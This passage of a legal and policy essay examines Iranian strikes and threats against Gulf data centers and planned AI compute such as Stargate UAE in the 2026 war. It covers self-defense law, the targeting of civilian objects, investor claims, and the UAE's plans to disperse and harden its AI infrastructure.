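Qatar and Bahrain reserved their right to self-defense in letters to the Council, and the UAE apparently exercised that right. A Wall Street Journal report, republished by To Vima, said the UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran from the early days of the war until the day after the April ceasefire announcement. The Journal's sources said the United States and Israel had coordinated the strikes with the UAE and supplied intelligence. The targets included the islands of Qeshm and Abu Musa.

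Iran's ambassador had already complained to the Security Council that Emirati drones had bombed Iranian islands three times on 1 April, according to *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026). The UAE's foreign ministry declined to comment on the reported strikes but referred to earlier statements that the country could respond to Iran's attacks "including militarily" (Amin, 2026).

If the reports are right, the UAE had a good basis for using force, since Iran was bombing it and the Security Council had affirmed its right to self-defense. The secrecy weakens its position, because Article 51 requires a state to report its acts of self-defense to the Council, which it can't do while declining to confirm them. Coordinating with Washington and Jerusalem also lets Iran argue that the UAE had joined their campaign, which many lawyers consider unlawful. And it became harder for the UAE to call itself a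 bystander, although Iran had attacked first.

In letters that Iranian state media reported on 19 March, Iran's ambassador accused Qatar, Kuwait and the UAE of letting others use their territory for attacks. He demanded that the UAE, a host state, pay for all the material and moral damage done to Iran, according to Iran International's *Iran protests to UN and seeks compensation from UAE* (2026). Qatar said its authorities would assess its own losses.

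A company whose data center is damaged in a strike may find it easier to bring a claim against the host state than against the attacker. Many investment treaties promise foreign investors "full protection and security", which obliges the host to take reasonable care to protect their property. Hickey and colleagues note that the same treaties often contain exceptions for national security. Contracts may excuse an operator that cannot deliver its service because of war, but some clauses cover only unforeseeable events. An operator that signs a contract in the Gulf after the 2026 strikes will struggle to argue that drone attacks were unforeseeable.

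### Threats against AI sites

The Amazon data centers were ordinary cloud sites, but Iran has since threatened compute meant specifically for AI. In April its armed forces released a video with a map that purported to show where the UAE was building Stargate UAE, and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location, near Al Dhafra Air Base, had not been public, but two people familiar with the matter later confirmed it to reporters.

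On 11 October Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened to attack cables, data centers and AI facilities in the region if intense fighting resumed, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). He told CNN on 30 November that "the heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet", as Cook (2026) reported in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*. He said Iran would hit the data centers that American companies were building in the region if Washington resumed its attacks. He predicted that this would cause the American stock market to collapse and a crisis worse than 1929, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*.

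The prediction is far-fetched. Stephen N R's article in the Emirati newspaper Gulf News, *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* (2026), points out that the United States will probably have about half of the world data center market by 2030 and that Gulf air defenses have intercepted many missiles and drones.

The legal problem with Rezaei's threat is that falling share prices, the reason he gave, are not a military advantage, so a strike made for that purpose would be aimed at a civilian object. A site under construction does not yet have any use, so the attacker would have to prove that an army was going to use it. Oracle's chairman has said that Stargate UAE could serve every Emirati government agency, which might include the defense ministry, but a remark about capacity is weak evidence that the military plans to use it.

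The threat itself may also be unlawful, because the International Court of Justice has said that a threat of force is illegal if carrying it out would be. The Council had already demanded in Resolution 2817 that Iran stop "any provocation or threats to neighboring States". Rezaei would answer that he was speaking only of what Iran would do if the United States attacked first. That condition could justify a threat against American forces, but not one against an unfinished data center in Abu Dhabi.

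The threats remain serious because the war has not ended. After the April ceasefire and the renewed fighting in June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 17 June meant to end the war, but the deal collapsed within days. On 11 July President Trump declared the ceasefire over, although talks continued (Holland and Alashray, 2026, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*). Three days later the US military restored its blockade of Iranian ports.

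By early December the blockade had turned back 163 commercial ships, and Iran was claiming that tankers had struck mines in the Strait of Hormuz, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. Trump said he was no longer seeking an agreement (Borbon, Nandkeolyar et al., 2026, *Middle East conflict*). The two sides still strike each other occasionally, but the intense fighting of the spring has not returned. Saudi Arabia and Qatar have signed a defense cooperation agreement.

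### Spreading out the Emirati campus

Soon after the first Iranian attacks, the UAE began to review its plans for AI infrastructure, which had called for 5 gigawatts of compute on a single 26-square-kilometer site in Abu Dhabi. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the first phase, Stargate UAE, would go ahead at that site with some extra protection, and that the rest would probably become a network of data centers across the country. The Straits Times carried the Reuters report in September.

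Officials were also considering building some facilities underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat desert, but the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah have mountains. The redesign includes interceptors for drones and missiles, and equipment to jam their signals. It would probably also include blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling.

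The plans are not final, and Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision or what the changes would cost. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details.

Dispersing data centers would reduce the damage from one salvo and the military advantage an attacker could claim from hitting any single site. It would also make them harder to defend, because each site needs its own interceptors, power lines and cooling. Burying a training cluster is difficult because its heat must be removed, and cooling equipment on the surface would remain exposed.

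The plan to move military data into mountains would separate it from civilian facilities, as the legal duty to protect civilians calls for, and would weaken an attacker's claim that the other halls served the army. But the plan also implies that the Emirati military will use part of the new network, and an enemy that does not know which part may guess. The air defenses pose a similar problem because a missile battery is a military objective wherever it stands. Placing one beside a data hall protects the hall but also puts a lawful target next to it.

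### How far this is a precedent

Iran hit commercial cloud sites in the first days of a much larger war, along with airports, energy installations and homes. It was not trying to stop a rival from finishing a powerful AI model, so nobody has yet had to decide whether a government may use force abroad because it fears what a model will be able to do. Iran's conduct does not support the argument for such a strike in peacetime, since Iran never made that argument.

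The Security Council's resolution is good evidence that governments reject bombing countries for hosting a rival's forces, but it is weaker evidence about attacks on data centers. The Council condemned a campaign against seven countries without discussing data centers by name, and it would almost certainly have adopted the same text if the drones had missed Amazon's buildings. A state that destroyed one campus with a few missiles, and showed that an enemy army was using it, would face a more divided Council.

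The United States and Israel bombed data centers in Tehran four days after Iran's strikes, so all three main parties to this war have reportedly attacked such sites. The Tehran strikes may make armies more willing to target data centers, and they make it harder for Washington to argue that these buildings are off limits in every war. They do not weaken a host country's rights, because the buildings were in Iran, which was a party to the war.

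A few drones disrupted Amazon data centers in the Gulf for more than half a year. The reported response was the bombing of at least two data centers in Tehran, when American and Israeli forces were already attacking Iran. A government that wanted to delay a rival's AI program and cared little about the law would notice how long the repairs took. It would also notice that Amazon's customers could move their work to other regions, which a lab training on tens of thousands of chips in one place could not easily do.
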